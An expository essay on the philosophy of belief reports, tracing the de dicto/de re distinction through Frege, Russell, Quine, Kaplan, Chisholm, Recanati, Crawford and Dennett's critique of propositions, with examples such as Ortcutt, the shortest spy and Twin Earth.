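# What beliefs are about: notional objects, Cambridge change and the de dicto / de re distinction

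## What a belief report says

A belief report is a sentence that says what someone believes, such as "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" or "Galileo believed that the earth moves". People use such sentences to explain and predict one another, mostly without trouble, but logicians have found them puzzling since the 1890s. Belief reports seem to break a rule of inference that holds for most other sentences, and nobody has settled whether a belief connects the believer to a thing in the world, a thought about the thing, or something else. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Beyond belief* (1982), argued that psychology needs only a description of how the world looks to the believer, and that his colleagues had mistaken some features of belief reports for features of belief. Judging that argument requires some concepts from logic and the philosophy of language, most of which one old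 story introduces.

### Oedipus and Jocasta

In Sophocles' play, Oedipus grows up in Corinth, taking the king and queen there for his parents. An oracle tells him that he will marry his mother, so he leaves. He comes to Thebes as a stranger and marries its widowed queen, Jocasta, who is in fact the mother who gave him up as a baby. Consider him shortly before the wedding:

- Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta.
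- Jocasta is Oedipus's mother.
- So, Oedipus wants to marry his mother.

The premises are true, but the conclusion seems plainly false, since Oedipus left home to avoid marrying his mother. Yet the conclusion differs from the first premise only in how it refers to Jocasta. The same substitution is valid in a sentence about what Oedipus did. He married Jocasta, so he married his mother, whatever he thought he was doing, and the horror of the play depends on that inference being valid.

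The example concerns a desire, but the same is true of beliefs. Oedipus believes that Jocasta is queen of Thebes, but he does not believe that his mother is queen of Thebes, because he thinks that his mother lives in Corinth.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* sets out the troublesome rule as a schema, under the name Identity Elimination. Here t₁ and t₂ are expressions that refer to things, and φ is the rest of a sentence:

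t₁ = t₂
φ(t₁)
Therefore, φ(t₂)

The substitution rule lets us infer "Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia" from "Istanbul is Constantinople" and "Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia". It is hard to see how the rule could fail, because if x and y are one object, whatever is true of x is true of y.

Oedipus does not know who Jocasta is, which explains why he never draws the conclusion himself. It does not explain how the rule can take anyone else from true premises to a false conclusion, because the rule has no premise about what Oedipus knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with Lois Lane, who admires Superman and ignores her colleague Clark Kent without realising that they are the same man. Lois surely realises that Superman is Superman. Swapping one name, as the rule allows, yields the false conclusion that she realises that Superman is Clark Kent.

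The comic-book case is in one respect a better example than the Greek one, because "Superman" and "Clark Kent" are both names. In the Greek case, "Jocasta" is a name but "his mother" is a description, and Bertrand Russell held that descriptions do not refer to things in the way names do. On his analysis, "Jocasta is his mother" means roughly that exactly one person is mother to Oedipus and that Jocasta is that person. The sentence is then not an identity between two referring expressions, so the rule does not apply to it.

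It is also hard to deny that the reports about Lois differ in truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives an argument based on a principle from the American philosopher Saul Kripke: if someone sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence, she believes what it expresses. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong", so she believes both things. If the names were interchangeable in a report of her beliefs, she would also believe that Clark Kent is strong, and would be contradicting herself. But Lois is rational and merely lacks a piece of information. The converse principle is that a person does not believe what she competently refuses to accept. Lois refuses "Clark Kent is strong", so she does not believe it, and anyone who swaps the names must say that she both does and does not believe it. Kripke himself suspected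 that the fault lay in the practice of reporting beliefs, not in the exchange of names. Dennett has his own version of this suspicion.

W. V. O. Quine, the American logician who did most to revive the problem, supplied the usual word for it. A report is opaque if swapping two names of the same thing can change its truth, and transparent if it cannot. One form of words may allow both readings. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, imagine someone who hopes that Jones will marry his sister, when Jones, unknown to him, is the Mad Strangler. There is a clear sense in which he does not hope that the Mad Strangler will marry her. They allow that one might also feel tempted to say that, in another sense, he does. (Philosophers call the opaque reading *de dicto*, and the one that relates the believer to the man himself *de re*.)

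### Propositions, and what words contribute to them

Quine once suggested treating a belief report as a kind of quotation. That would explain why substitution fails, since names for the same thing can't be freely exchanged inside quotation marks. "Istanbul" has eight letters and "Constantinople" does not, though they name the same city. On this proposal, to believe that Superman can fly is to hold true the English sentence "Superman can fly". But a Czech who knows no English can believe that Superman can fly without having an opinion about any English sentence.

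On the traditional view, she and Lois share a proposition. A proposition is something true or false that a person can believe, doubt or hope, and it is what a that-clause is supposed to name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses Galileo to show why philosophers wanted such things. Galileo believed that the earth moves, and so do we. He might have said "La terra si muove", but the belief is the same, and it is true under the same condition, that the earth moves. A propositional attitude is a state of mind directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives its standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Someone else may doubt or fear the same proposition.

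Most attitudes are roughly either belief-like or desire-like. A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. Oedipus's wish fits this scheme if we rewrite it as a desire that he marry Jocasta, though philosophers and linguists dispute whether every report of wanting or seeking can be rewritten this way.

The propositional-attitude model, which goes back to Russell and the German logician Gottlob Frege, holds that to believe something is to stand in a relation to a proposition. If Galileo and a person living now can believe the same proposition, it is in neither of their heads. Frege concluded that propositions belong to a "third realm", neither physical nor mental. Russell once agreed, but by 1918 he was calling propositions "curious shadowy things". Dennett objects that nothing could play all the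 roles philosophers have assigned to propositions.

A proposition can explain the case of Lois only if it depends on more than which things the words pick out. The reference of a name is the thing it stands for. The extension of a general term is the collection of things it is true of, and its intension is, roughly, the condition a thing must meet to be in that collection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the stock example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which have the same extension, because every creature with one organ has the other, but different intensions. A student can believe that an animal has a heart without believing that it has a kidney.

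Logicians often define an expression's intension as what it picks out in each possible world, that is, in each way things could have gone. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in intension because there could have been creatures with hearts and no kidneys. This definition works well for statements about what is possible or necessary, but it does not explain how Lois can believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can. Kripke argued that a proper name picks out the same individual in every possible world, and if he was right, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same intension. Belief reports are therefore more sensitive to wording than statements about possibility are.

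Frege answered in 1892 that a name has both a reference and a sense, which is a way of presenting the thing it refers to. "Hesperus" presents the planet Venus as the evening star and "Phosphorus" presents it as the morning star, which is why a person can learn something from hearing that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Frege added that a name inside a that-clause refers to its ordinary sense. On this view, the two names refer to different things in "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" and "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining", so Identity Elimination does not allow us to exchange them. The rule is still valid, even though Ava may believe one thing without believing the other.

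Many ordinary reports are hard to fit to this account, though it is elegant and handles Oedipus very well. Suppose Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the listener learns nothing from the word "I" about how Alice thinks of him. She does not think of him as "I". A similar problem arises with "Many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics." Each believer may think of Smith in a different way, and the speaker need not know any of these ways. Followers of Frege reply that the believer's way of thinking need only be suitably similar to the speaker's, but they then have to say what counts as similar. The difficulty arises because speakers sometimes choose their words to fit the believer's view of a thing and sometimes just to let the listener know which thing they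 mean.

### Beliefs about what does not exist

Philosophers call the aboutness of beliefs, desires and other mental states intentionality. The word has no special connection with intending to do something. It also differs from intensionality, with an *s*, which is a feature of language in which expressions with the same extension are not interchangeable. Dennett and Haugeland explain intentionality by contrasting a belief, which can be about icebergs, with an iceberg, which is not about anything.

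Aboutness looks like a relation between a believer and a thing, but a peculiar one, because the thing need not exist. Cleopatra could kiss Caesar only if he existed, whereas the ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus, who didn't. People have also believed in Poseidon, chemists once held beliefs about phlogiston, and a person can want a two-ton diamond though no such stone has ever existed. Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who brought the topic into modern philosophy, concluded that thinking of something requires only that the thinker exist. He wondered whether such thinking was a relation or only resembled one.

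Dennett and Haugeland reject the proposal that these beliefs are about ideas, which would mean that a belief in Poseidon is about the idea in the worshipper's mind, since that idea exists even though Poseidon does not. Everyone, atheists included, can agree that the idea exists, but the worshipper believes that Poseidon himself exists. Similarly, someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one and still lacks the diamond. The proposal also gets ordinary beliefs wrong, since a belief that London is crowded is about the city.

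Russell's analysis of descriptions does better. Take the belief that Pegasus does not exist. If it is true, there seems to be nothing for it to be about. Russell treated most ordinary names as shorthand for descriptions, so that "Pegasus" might abbreviate "the winged horse". A sentence of the form "the F is G" then becomes:

∃x[Fx & ∀y(Fy → y = x) & Gx]

The formula means that exactly one thing is F and that thing is G. It makes sense even if no part of it names a winged horse. To deny that Pegasus exists is to deny that there is exactly one winged horse, and a person can believe that without standing in any relation to Pegasus. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong instead accepted that there are objects, such as the fountain of youth, that have all their properties except existence. Most analytic philosophers have sided with Russell, although Kripke's work on names seriously weakened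 the idea that names abbreviate descriptions.

On either treatment, a belief can have a definite content even when nothing in the world corresponds to it. Believing that Santa Claus is generous is different from believing that Poseidon is generous. Dennett and Haugeland point out that this is another case of opacity. The two names have the same reference, in that neither refers to anything, but swapping them changes which belief the speaker reports.

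### Attributing beliefs in order to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, instead asks what people gain from attributing beliefs. He describes a strategy of prediction that he calls the intentional stance. To use it on something, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. One could also predict from physics, or from knowledge of what the thing was designed to do, as people do with alarm clocks, but for a person or a chess-playing computer those methods are usually hopeless in practice. Dennett claims that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts, and that to believe that p is to be such a system when the most predictive interpretation of it includes the belief that p. He considers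 a lectern that "believes" it stands at the centre of the civilised world and "wants" to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but everybody already knew that it would, so the attribution adds no predictive power. Anyone may adopt the stance towards anything, but Dennett insists that whether it works is an objective fact.

This differs from the more common view, on which a believer has a representation in the head with the same content as the belief. Dennett accepts that complicated believers need complicated insides, but on his account we find out what a system believes by interpreting its behaviour in its surroundings, and those surroundings help determine what its beliefs are about. His example is a thermostat. It has no concept of a boiler, so it is hard to say that it believes the boiler is on. The same mechanism, attached to a different sensor and switch, could regulate the water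 in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state concerns this boiler only because someone has wired it to this boiler. As engineers add eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying the fuel, the device would work in fewer and fewer other settings, and it becomes more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

Someone who says that the simple thermostat believes the boiler is on describes the thermostat's internal state and also mentions what it is connected to. Similarly, "Oedipus wants to marry his mother" describes Oedipus's desire using a fact he doesn't know, that Jocasta is his mother. These examples raise the question of how much a belief report describes the believer and how much it describes the world.

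## The de dicto and de re readings

A report can be ambiguous even when it contains no names to swap. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, gave the example "I want a sloop", a sloop being a small sailing boat. The speaker may want a particular sloop, or she may want only "relief from slooplessness", as Quine put it, in which case any sloop will do. The first is wanting in the relational sense, because it relates the speaker to a particular boat, and the second is wanting in the notional sense.

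Some languages mark the difference. In Spanish, "Procuro un perro que habla", with an indicative verb, means that the speaker is looking for a certain dog, which talks. With the subjunctive "hable", it means that any talking dog would do. English leaves the difference to context, though a pronoun can show which reading is meant. Salmon's *Puzzles about Intensionality* gives the example "Quine wishes he owned a sloop, but it is a lemon." If "it" is a lemon, there must be some actual boat that Quine wants.

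"Ralph believes that someone is a spy" has the same two readings. Write Bᵣ for "Ralph believes that", ∃x for "there is at least one thing x such that", and Spy(x) for "x is a spy". The readings are then:

Bᵣ ∃x Spy(x)

∃x Bᵣ Spy(x)

The de dicto reading, Bᵣ ∃x Spy(x), means "Ralph believes that there are spies", and the de re reading, ∃x Bᵣ Spy(x), means "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy". The formulas contain the same symbols in a different order, so they differ in scope, the part of a formula that an expression governs. When the quantifier ∃x is inside the scope of Bᵣ, it is part of what Ralph believes, and the report can be true even if there are no spies. When it is outside, the speaker asserts that there is a person whom Ralph suspects. Quine called the difference "vast", since most people believe that there are spies and few suspect anyone in particular.

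### Ralph and Ortcutt

Quine thought the de re formula made no sense, even though it looks clear, and he told a story to show why. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he thinks the man is a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a respected, grey-haired man in the community. He remembers seeing this man once, at the beach, and believes he is not a spy. Ralph does not realise that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy?

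If we say that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, we must add that Ralph sincerely says "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy". We could instead keep to Ralph's own view and report that he believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man at the beach is one. Because the two descriptions fit one man, both reports can be true only if they are opaque. But then, Quine reasoned, neither report is really about Ortcutt, and we may not replace the description with an "x". A variable stands for the man himself, however anyone describes him, and whether Ralph believes him to be a spy seems to depend entirely on the description.

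Quine wanted to keep "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy", so he rewrote it. He added a second belief relation to the one between a believer and a proposition. The new relation holds between a believer, a property and an object, as in "Ralph believes spyhood of Ortcutt". "Ortcutt" now stands outside the expression for what Ralph believes, so any other name of the man can replace it, and "There is someone of whom Ralph believes spyhood" makes sense. Ralph also believes non-spyhood of Ortcutt, because he thinks the man at the beach, who is also Ortcutt, is not a spy. Quine accepted this but denied that Ralph was contradicting himself, since Ralph does not credit anybody with the property of being both a spy and not a spy.

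Salmon (1995), in *Relational Belief*, argues that the rewriting was unnecessary. He considers the sentence "In 1978, x was a Republican", which is true with "George Bush" in place of "x" but false with "the United States President", although Bush was the President in 1990, when Salmon was writing. It still makes sense to ask whether Bush himself was a Republican in 1978, and he was. Similarly, the different results from two descriptions of Ortcutt do not show that it is senseless to ask whether Ortcutt himself is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, and Salmon thinks that he is. Russell had already supplied something for Ralph to believe in such a case, a singular proposition, which has Ortcutt himself as a constituent instead of a description of him. One may doubt that people believe such propositions, but the idea is coherent, and that is enough to rescue the formula ∃x Bᵣ Spy(x).

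### Exportation and the shortest spy

In telling the story, Quine moved from "Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is not a spy" to "Ralph believes of the man seen at the beach that he is not a spy". He called this step exportation. In general, it is the inference from "Ralph believes that the F is G" to "there is a thing, the F, of which Ralph believes that it is G". In 1956 Quine took it to be valid. This seems plausible, because if the F exists and Ralph believes that the F is G, it is hard to see what else his belief could be about.

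Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, found a case in which it goes badly wrong:

1. Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two have the same height. He concludes that one of them is the shortest, and so believes that the shortest spy is a spy.
2. There is in fact exactly one shortest spy.
3. By exportation, Ralph believes of that person that he or she is a spy.
4. So there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

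Ralph has moved from Bᵣ ∃x Spy(x) to ∃x Bᵣ Spy(x) by reasoning alone. The de re report was supposed to express something that would interest the F.B.I., but Kaplan remarks that the F.B.I. would not care about Ralph's opinions on the heights of spies. The same problem arises without the odd assumption about height. Two people cannot be born at exactly the same place and moment, so one could rank all spies by the time and place of their birth and speak of "the least spy" instead. If exportation always held, almost anyone who believed in spies could come to have a belief about a particular one.

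*Relational Belief Reports* (Recanati 2000) recounts that Quine rejected exportation in 1977 and eventually gave up the distinction between notional and relational belief too. Others have tried to work out when exportation is legitimate.

### Vivid names

Ralph plays no part in connecting the phrase "the shortest spy" to the person it picks out. Kaplan thought this was the fault in the argument, and he explained it by comparing names (in which he included descriptions) with pictures. A photograph is of whoever stood in front of the camera, even if it looks like someone else. One recent photograph of Kaplan resembled the entertainer Steve Allen, and another resembled nothing at all. Conversely, a drawing of an imaginary man is of nobody, even if somebody looks exactly like it. Likewise, a name can fit a person who had no part in how the speaker came to use it.

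Kaplan therefore allowed a name to represent a person to Ralph only on three conditions:

- the name denotes the person;
- it is a name of that person for Ralph, which requires that the person played a significant part in the chain of events through which Ralph acquired it;
- it is vivid, meaning roughly that it is rich enough in detail to give its bearer, real or not, a major role in the "inner story" made up of everything Ralph believes.

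"Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy" then means that some name represents Ortcutt to Ralph, and that Ralph believes the sentence formed by adding "is a spy" to that name. This defines de re belief in terms of de dicto belief and a connection with the world.

Under the causal condition, Ralph's belief that the shortest spy is a spy does not count as a belief about that person, but he can have a belief about that person in some other way. Cohen (2008) supposes that Ralph suspects a man he saw on the 72 bus, who, unknown to Ralph, is the shortest spy. Ralph's suspicion is then a belief about the shortest spy.

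Another of Kaplan's cases shows why vividness is needed. Sherlock Holmes has just examined a body. His description "the murderer" denotes the murderer, and it has the right kind of history because the murderer left the evidence. If those two conditions were enough, there would already be someone whom Holmes believed to be the murderer, though he has established only that there has been a murder. As the evidence accumulates, his description becomes vivid, and at some point we can say that he has a suspect.

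Kaplan's theory also handles changes of mind. Suppose that Ralph comes to suspend judgement about whether the man at the beach is a spy, while still believing that the man in the brown hat is one. In Quine's notation, "Ralph does not believe spyhood of Ortcutt" contradicts "Ralph believes spyhood of Ortcutt". Kaplan can say instead that two names represent Ortcutt to Ralph, and that Ralph believes that the bearer of the first is a spy but not that the bearer of the second is. Crawford (2008), in a defence of Quine that borrows his title, *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, replies that Quine can draw the same distinction by including Ralph's way of thinking of Ortcutt in the property. Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is the man in the brown hat and a spy, but not that he is the man at the beach and a spy. The two solutions differ in notation more than in substance, since both have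 to mention how Ralph is thinking of Ortcutt.

The weak point is vividness, which Kaplan concedes comes in degrees and depends on one's interests. A clothier, for example, may find a nude portrait lacking in detail. If a belief counts as de re only when a name is vivid enough for somebody's purposes, it is hard to treat de re belief as a basic kind of mental state. The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed instead that the believer must know who the person is, but what counts as knowing this also varies with context. In a passage that Crawford quotes, Quine complained that sometimes we see the face and want the name, and sometimes the reverse. Burdick (1991), in *A notorious affair called exportation*, criticises both restrictions and would allow exportation without any restriction.

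### The latitudinarian view

Roderick Chisholm called the unrestricted view "latitudinarian". *Knowledge and Belief* (Chisholm 1976) defines it as the view that a person believes a thing to be F if she accepts a proposition entailing that something is both C and F, where C is a property that the thing has and that only one thing can have at a time. When Gerald Ford was President, anyone who believed that the President was in Washington thereby believed of Ford that he was in Washington, even if she had never heard of him. On this view, the argument about the shortest spy is sound, but its conclusion is less exciting than it seems.

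Chisholm takes the best example in its favour from Ernest Sosa. A lieutenant tells his sergeant that the shortest man in the platoon should go first. He doesn't know that a new man, Shorty, has joined and is now the shortest. The sergeant tells Shorty, "The Lieutenant believes it is best that you go first." Sosa thinks this is true. Chisholm imagines Shorty replying that the lieutenant can hardly believe that, since he doesn't even know Shorty exists. Chisholm agrees with Shorty. He thinks the sergeant's statement was good enough for practical purposes, but strictly the sergeant should have said that the lieutenant's belief implies that Shorty should go first.

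Chisholm accordingly also requires the believer to know some proposition which implies that the thing has C. (His paper rejects latitudinarianism, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* lists him among the latitudinarians.) Suppose that Robinson believes that the tallest spy is secretive. Chisholm says that to believe this of the tallest spy, Robinson would first have to know that no two spies tie for tallest, and that probably nobody knows this. He does not require Robinson to know who the spy is, since someone can believe that the man on the corner is wearing a hat without having any idea who he is.

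The reply works for Robinson only because nobody keeps records that would show there is exactly one tallest spy. A clerk with a complete but anonymous list of spies' heights, in which one height is greater than the rest, would know this. She might then come to believe that the tallest spy is secretive. By Chisholm's definition she would have a belief about that spy, even if she shared an office with him and never connected him with the list. Knowing that exactly one thing fits a description does not seem to provide the contact with that thing that Chisholm was after.

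Ordinary speech largely supports the latitudinarians. In *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports*, Openshaw imagines that the Queen decides to give a medal to one of MI6's spies and leaves the choice to her assistant, M. With the help of a die, M picks the best spy posted in Asia, whose name is Bond, and tells the Queen only that she has selected someone. At the ceremony, which the Queen does not attend, M announces, "The Queen believes that Bond is a hero." The remark seems true, though the Queen has never met Bond or heard his name.

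But the latitudinarian view leaves out a difference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a case in which Bill is the only person at Disneyland. Sally believes, on general grounds, that there is exactly one person there and that anyone there is happy. Brenda has been watching Bill from her hotel room and has seen how much he is enjoying himself. A latitudinarian will say that both women believe Bill to be happy. But only Brenda could pick Bill out of a crowd, and only she would change her mind if he burst into tears.

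Philosophers describe Brenda's thought as singular and Sally's as general. A singular thought is about a particular thing in the way that a thought about a cat in front of you is. A thought about the first cat born at sea, whichever cat that was, is general. Many philosophers hold that singular thought requires acquaintance, meaning perception of the object or some other informative link to it. As Openshaw explains, examples like that of the Queen seem to refute this view. If M's report is true, the Queen has a belief about Bond himself, and therefore a singular thought about him, even though she has no special link with him. Openshaw doubts that the truth of the report shows her thought to be singular, because people may use Bond's name to report a belief that she holds only in general terms.

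### Three distinctions

Philosophers writing about belief often use the terms "de re", "relational", "transparent" and "singular" as if they were interchangeable. Recanati and Crawford both attribute much of the confusion about exportation to conflating different distinctions, and at least three of these distinctions are worth keeping separate.

Quantifiers and descriptions can create scope ambiguities even in sentences that have nothing to do with belief. "The President will be in danger" may be about the current President or whoever is President at the time. Recanati points out that an ordinary name creates no such ambiguity. "Cicero will be in danger" means the same thing on either reading.

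Transparency concerns whether the speaker's choice of words reflects how the believer thinks. On the transparent reading of "Ralph believes that Cicero denounced Catiline", "Tully", another name for the same Roman, could replace "Cicero", but on the opaque reading it could not, because the report also conveys that Ralph thinks of the man as Cicero. Even on the opaque reading, the speaker still refers to Cicero, and the truth of Ralph's belief still depends on what Cicero did. Recanati paraphrases this reading as "Ralph believes of Cicero, thought of as 'Cicero', that he denounced Catiline". If that is right, Quine was wrong to conclude that opaque reports of Ralph's beliefs were not about Ortcutt.

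The contrast between singular and general applies to beliefs, not sentences. On Recanati's test, a belief is singular if there is some object such that the belief is true if and only if that object meets a certain condition. The belief that Quine was a student of Carnap is singular, since its truth depends on those two men. The belief that there are spies is general, since any spy would make it true. The belief that the shortest spy is left-handed is also general, because its truth depends on whether the shortest spy, whoever that is, is left-handed, and not on whether any particular person is.

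These distinctions are independent of each other. "Ralph believes that a certain cabinet member is a spy" is about a particular person, but it also suggests that Ralph knows he is a cabinet member, so it is relational and opaque. For the opposite combination, Recanati imagines James, who has worked out that the shortest eye doctor must be shorter than the shortest spy but doesn't know the word "oculist". Someone may still report that James believes that the shortest oculist is shorter than the shortest spy. The report uses the speaker's wording, and James has no particular person in mind.

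Recanati uses this to defend a limited form of exportation. The step is valid if the that-clause contains a genuine name, and invalid if it contains a description with narrow scope, such as "the shortest spy". This is neat, but it relies heavily on names. A child may believe that Santa Claus will come tonight, though there is nobody of whom the child believes it. Recanati answers that a parent who reports this belief is pretending to refer to someone. The report about the Queen is also awkward for him, because it contains a genuine name, yet her belief appears to be general.

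Crawford instead thinks that a relational belief only has to relate the believer to a particular object, and that philosophers were wrong to also require that the believer be able to identify it. Suppose a circus hires Ernest to catch its escaped lions. He is hunting those particular lions, though he has never seen them. Similarly, Ralph may overhear that the man in T. S. Eliot's poem "Mr. Apollinax" believed that mathematics reduces to logic. If that man is Bertrand Russell, Ralph has a belief about Russell, even if he knows nothing else about him. Crawford calls such states "weakly epistemic" and reserves "strongly epistemic" for those that also involve recognition, acquaintance or knowing who someone is. He suspects that examples about spies misled people, because we expect someone who suspects a spy to be able to point him out.

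This removes the paradox of the shortest spy, but if a description that fits one thing is enough for a relational belief, the gap that Quine called vast can shrink to the difference between thinking "some spy" and thinking "the shortest spy". The F.B.I. would care instead about the difference between weakly and strongly epistemic beliefs, which a quantifier in front of Bᵣ does not mark.

### A mixed report

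Real reports often combine the readings. Suppose that Ralph hears a stranger on a train complain that his wife can never tell him where she works. Ralph concludes that the stranger's wife is a spy. The stranger is Bill, and a friend of Bill's reports, "Ralph believes that Bill's wife is a spy." Ralph has never heard Bill's name and has never met his wife. The natural reading is de re about Bill and de dicto about the wife:

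∃x[x = Bill & Bᵣ ∃y(y is married to x & Spy(y))]

In English, Ralph believes of Bill that he has a wife who is a spy. The belief operator stands between the two quantifiers. If Bill is a bachelor who was showing off, the report is still true on this reading, because it doesn't require Bill to have a wife, only Ralph to believe that he does. It would be false if "Bill's wife" had wide scope, since there would be no wife for Ralph to have a belief about.

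On this reading, the position of "Bill" is transparent, so the friend could have used any other name for him. But even if Bill's wife is the mayor, the friend may not report that Ralph believes that the mayor is a spy. Quine already had a notation for such cases. In "Tom believes *y*(*y* denounced Catiline) of Cicero", we may replace "Cicero" with "Tully", but we may not freely replace "Catiline".

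Ralph's belief is singular with respect to Bill, whom he has seen and heard, and general with respect to the wife, whoever she may be. Crawford would probably object to the second half of that. If Bill does have exactly one wife, Ralph's description fits her, and on Crawford's view that relates him to her, if only weakly. Either way, "de re" describes one position in the report and not the whole of it, and still less the whole of Ralph's belief. (Dennett goes further and denies that the distinction divides beliefs into kinds at all.)

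No placement of the quantifiers seems to fit some reports. Salmon discusses an example from the philosopher Peter Geach: Hob thinks that a witch has made Bob's mare ill, and Nob wonders whether she killed Cob's sow. "She" refers back to the witch, which suggests that the quantifier should stand outside both men's thoughts. But then the report could be true only if there were a witch. If we put the quantifier inside Hob's thought, "she" has nothing to refer back to. Salmon concludes that false beliefs create mythical witches, which are real abstract objects but not witches. Few people will find that easy to accept, but Hob and Nob do seem to be thinking about the same witch.

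### Beliefs about oneself

A belief about oneself as oneself is called *de se*, and it requires more than a de re belief that happens to be about the believer. Suppose Ralph sees a shifty man in a shop window and takes him for a spy, not realising he is looking at his own reflection. Ralph believes of Ralph that he is a spy, but he would not say "I am a spy", and he is more likely to call the police than to hide from them. Quine rendered "Someone believes he is Napoleon" as "There is someone who believes, of that same person, the property of being Napoleon". That would also be true of a man who mistook his own reflection for Napoleon, so it leaves out what is special about the deluded man who thinks "I am Napoleon". Adding a name or a description does not help, because Ralph could lose his memory, read a newspaper story about Ralph the spy-catcher, and believe every word without realising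 it was about him.

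## Dennett's case against propositions as the objects of belief

When Ralph's memory returns, he realises that he is the spy-catcher he has been reading about. He has learned something, but it is hard to find a proposition that he believes now and did not believe while he was reading. Dennett thought that puzzles of this kind came from a fault in the idea of a proposition. In the first half of "Beyond Belief" he argues that philosophers since Frege have expected propositions to do three jobs, and that nothing can do them all. (It is a long first half. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"*, feared that readers would get bored during fifty pages on the failings of rival models.)

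### What a proposition has to do

The three jobs are:

- (a) A proposition has a definite truth value. If Ann believes something true and Ben believes something false, they believe different propositions.
- (b) A proposition consists of intensions. The proposition that Oedipus marries Jocasta therefore differs from the proposition that he marries his mother.
- (c) A mind can grasp it.

Propositions must have truth values because beliefs are right or wrong, and because people who disagree have to be disagreeing about something. They must have intensions because predicting what Oedipus will do requires treating "marrying Jocasta" and "marrying his mother" as different prospects. Dennett also takes an intension to determine an extension, so expressions that apply to different things cannot share an intension.

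Grasping is harder to define. The word is a metaphor, since nobody can literally take hold of something in Frege's third realm. Dennett needs it to mean at least that a person who grasps one proposition differs psychologically from a person who grasps another instead. Otherwise the difference between the propositions could not help explain why the two people behave differently.

### Three candidates

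Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing a proposition is, and Dennett considers three conceptions.

Some philosophers think of propositions as resembling sentences, with parts and a syntax, though not necessarily in English or any other spoken language. This view easily distinguishes a proposition that names Jocasta from one that describes her as Oedipus's mother, because the two have different parts. A mind could also grasp such a proposition fairly literally, by containing a copy of it. But the view has trouble explaining truth. The sentence "I am Napoleon" is true only when Napoleon says it. A string of parts is true or false only once something settles what the parts stand for, and a copy of the string inside somebody's head doesn't seem to settle that.

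A proposition might instead be the set of possible worlds in which it is true. It then has a definite truth value, which depends on whether the actual world is in the set. Oedipus is no problem either, because Jocasta is not his mother in some possible worlds, so the two marriages correspond to different sets. But "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" give the same set if Kripke is right about names, and arithmetic raises a worse problem. Since 91 is 7 times 13, it is not prime in any possible world. The set for "91 is prime" is therefore empty, and so is the set for "2 + 2 = 5". Yet many people would accept that 91 is prime if asked in a hurry, while nobody would accept that 2 + 2 = 5. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker explains that this difference is lost because standard theories treat the structure of a sentence as a recipe for working out its content, not as part of the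 content. One can put some of that structure back into the proposition, but the proposition then begins to look like a sentence again.

On the remaining conception, a proposition is an arrangement of real objects and properties, like Russell's singular proposition about Ortcutt, and it is true if the objects have the properties. This conception handles intensions worst, since it implies that Lois believes and disbelieves the same proposition. It is also odd to say that a mind grasps a man or a mountain. Frege wrote to Russell that Mont Blanc itself was not part of the thought that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high, and Russell replied that it was.

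Sometimes there is no object to put into the arrangement. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier believed that a planet called Vulcan was disturbing the orbit of Mercury. There is no such planet, but he certainly believed something. Salmon puts a mythical object in the planet's place, of the same sort as the witch Hob and Nob were thinking about.

Philosophers have tried to repair each of these conceptions. Dennett argues more generally that no repair will succeed, because whatever has a definite truth value is not what the believer grasps. He takes his evidence from Hilary Putnam, John Perry and David Kaplan.

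### Twin Earth

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except for one liquid. The clear liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain is a compound Putnam calls XYZ, which has a different structure from H₂O. Everyone on Earth has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate there. (Human bodies are mostly H₂O, so this is strictly impossible, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The story is set in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could tell the liquids apart.

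Putnam holds that "water" refers to H₂O when people on Earth say it and to XYZ when their twins do. On his account, the word has an unnoticed indexical component, like the one in "here". Water is whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff around here, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Two people can therefore be in the same psychological state and mean different things. Putnam was attacking a theory that claims both that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state and that the meaning determines what the word applies to. He concluded that these claims could not both be true.

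To turn this into a problem about belief, suppose somebody secretly carries a glass of H₂O to Twin Earth. An Earthling looks at a similar glass at home, her twin looks at the smuggled one, and each thinks "That is water." The Earthling is right and her twin is wrong. If propositions must have definite truth values, the two believe different propositions. But nothing in either of them, psychological or physical, corresponds to the difference.

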